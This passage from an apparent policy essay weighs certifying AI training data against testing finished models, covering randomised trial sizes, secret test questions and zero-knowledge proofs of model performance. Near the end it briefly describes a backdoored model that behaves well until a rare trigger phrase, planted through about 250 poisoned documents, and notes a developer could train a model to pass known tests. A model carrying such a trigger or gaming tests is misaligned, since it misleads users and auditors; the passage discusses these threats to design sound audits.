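Practical problems would increase these numbers. Projects from the same company tend to succeed or fail together. If each company entered five projects and their results were slightly correlated, at 0.1, the requirement would rise from 435 to about 610. Some developers will also abandon certification partway through. The organisers must still count their projects in the certification group, because dropouts are likely to have the worst data and excluding them would bring back the selection effect. If a fifth drop out and gain nothing, the average fall shrinks from five points to four, and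 the trial needs about 720 projects per group.

The organisers should record the Merkle root of each project's data at the start and end of the trial, and measure the certified property both times. If developers cleaned their data and failures didn't fall, the standard is probably measuring the wrong property. If the data didn't change either, certification didn't affect what developers did. A third group could receive the certifier's findings privately, with no certificate to show customers. If this group improved as much as the certified group, the improvement would be due to the inspection, and the certificate itself would add little.

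A trial of this size would be expensive, but fine-tuning projects, unlike pretraining runs, are numerous and short. A government that planned to require certificates could run the trial during the first year by randomly choosing which companies must comply first. The result would apply to fine-tuning by ordinary companies, but not to the largest developers, which are too few for such a trial and already do far more testing of their own.

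### Certifying the model instead

If the certifier has to train and test models anyway, it could certify the developer's finished model instead. Pasfield compares regulating AI by the computing power used in training to having a medicines regulator examine a drug's ingredients but not the drug. The comparison applies equally to training data. A chatbot's answers also depend on the developer's instructions, the documents it can search and later adjustments, none of which a data certificate covers.

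Pasfield proposes certifying products for particular uses, such as mental-health coaching. Experts would write realistic questions and reference answers, agree on a pass mark, and publish some of the questions while keeping the rest secret. They would keep replacing the secret ones so that the answers didn't leak into training data. Testing the product this way avoids most of the difficulties with data certificates, because the certifier doesn't have to verify the training run, extend results from a small model to a large one, or guess how datasets will interact.

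Model testing can also protect trade secrets with less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a fixed model meets a target on data the auditor chooses, without revealing the model's parameters or training data. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the model trained. According to Xia and colleagues, proving the main operations for one 512-token passage took 131 seconds on a 13-billion-parameter model. The developer must fix the model before learning what the test data will be, because otherwise the developer could train the model to pass.

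One reply is that data checks come before training, when a developer can still remove the cause of a problem. If the developer learns of it afterwards, it may have to choose between delaying a product and covering up the symptom. Checking early saves a lot of money in pretraining, but much less in fine-tuning, where a developer can often afford to train again.

Tests can miss behaviour that the training data would reveal. A model may behave well until a user types a particular phrase that testers are very unlikely to guess. Someone searching the data might notice 250 documents in which the same odd phrase precedes nonsense. As Choi and colleagues argue, auditors can also aim their tests better if they know what the model was trained on. An auditor who finds thousands of sales conversations in the data has a reason to test whether the model misleads customers about price.

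These replies support using data checks to supplement model tests. A hospital that can pay for only one of the two should have the finished chatbot tested on the questions its patients ask. A company that sells the same dataset to a hundred developers has no finished model to certify. It can help them most by supplying a signed dataset with measured error rates and the results of training named reference models on the data. Each developer can then compare those results with tests of its own model.
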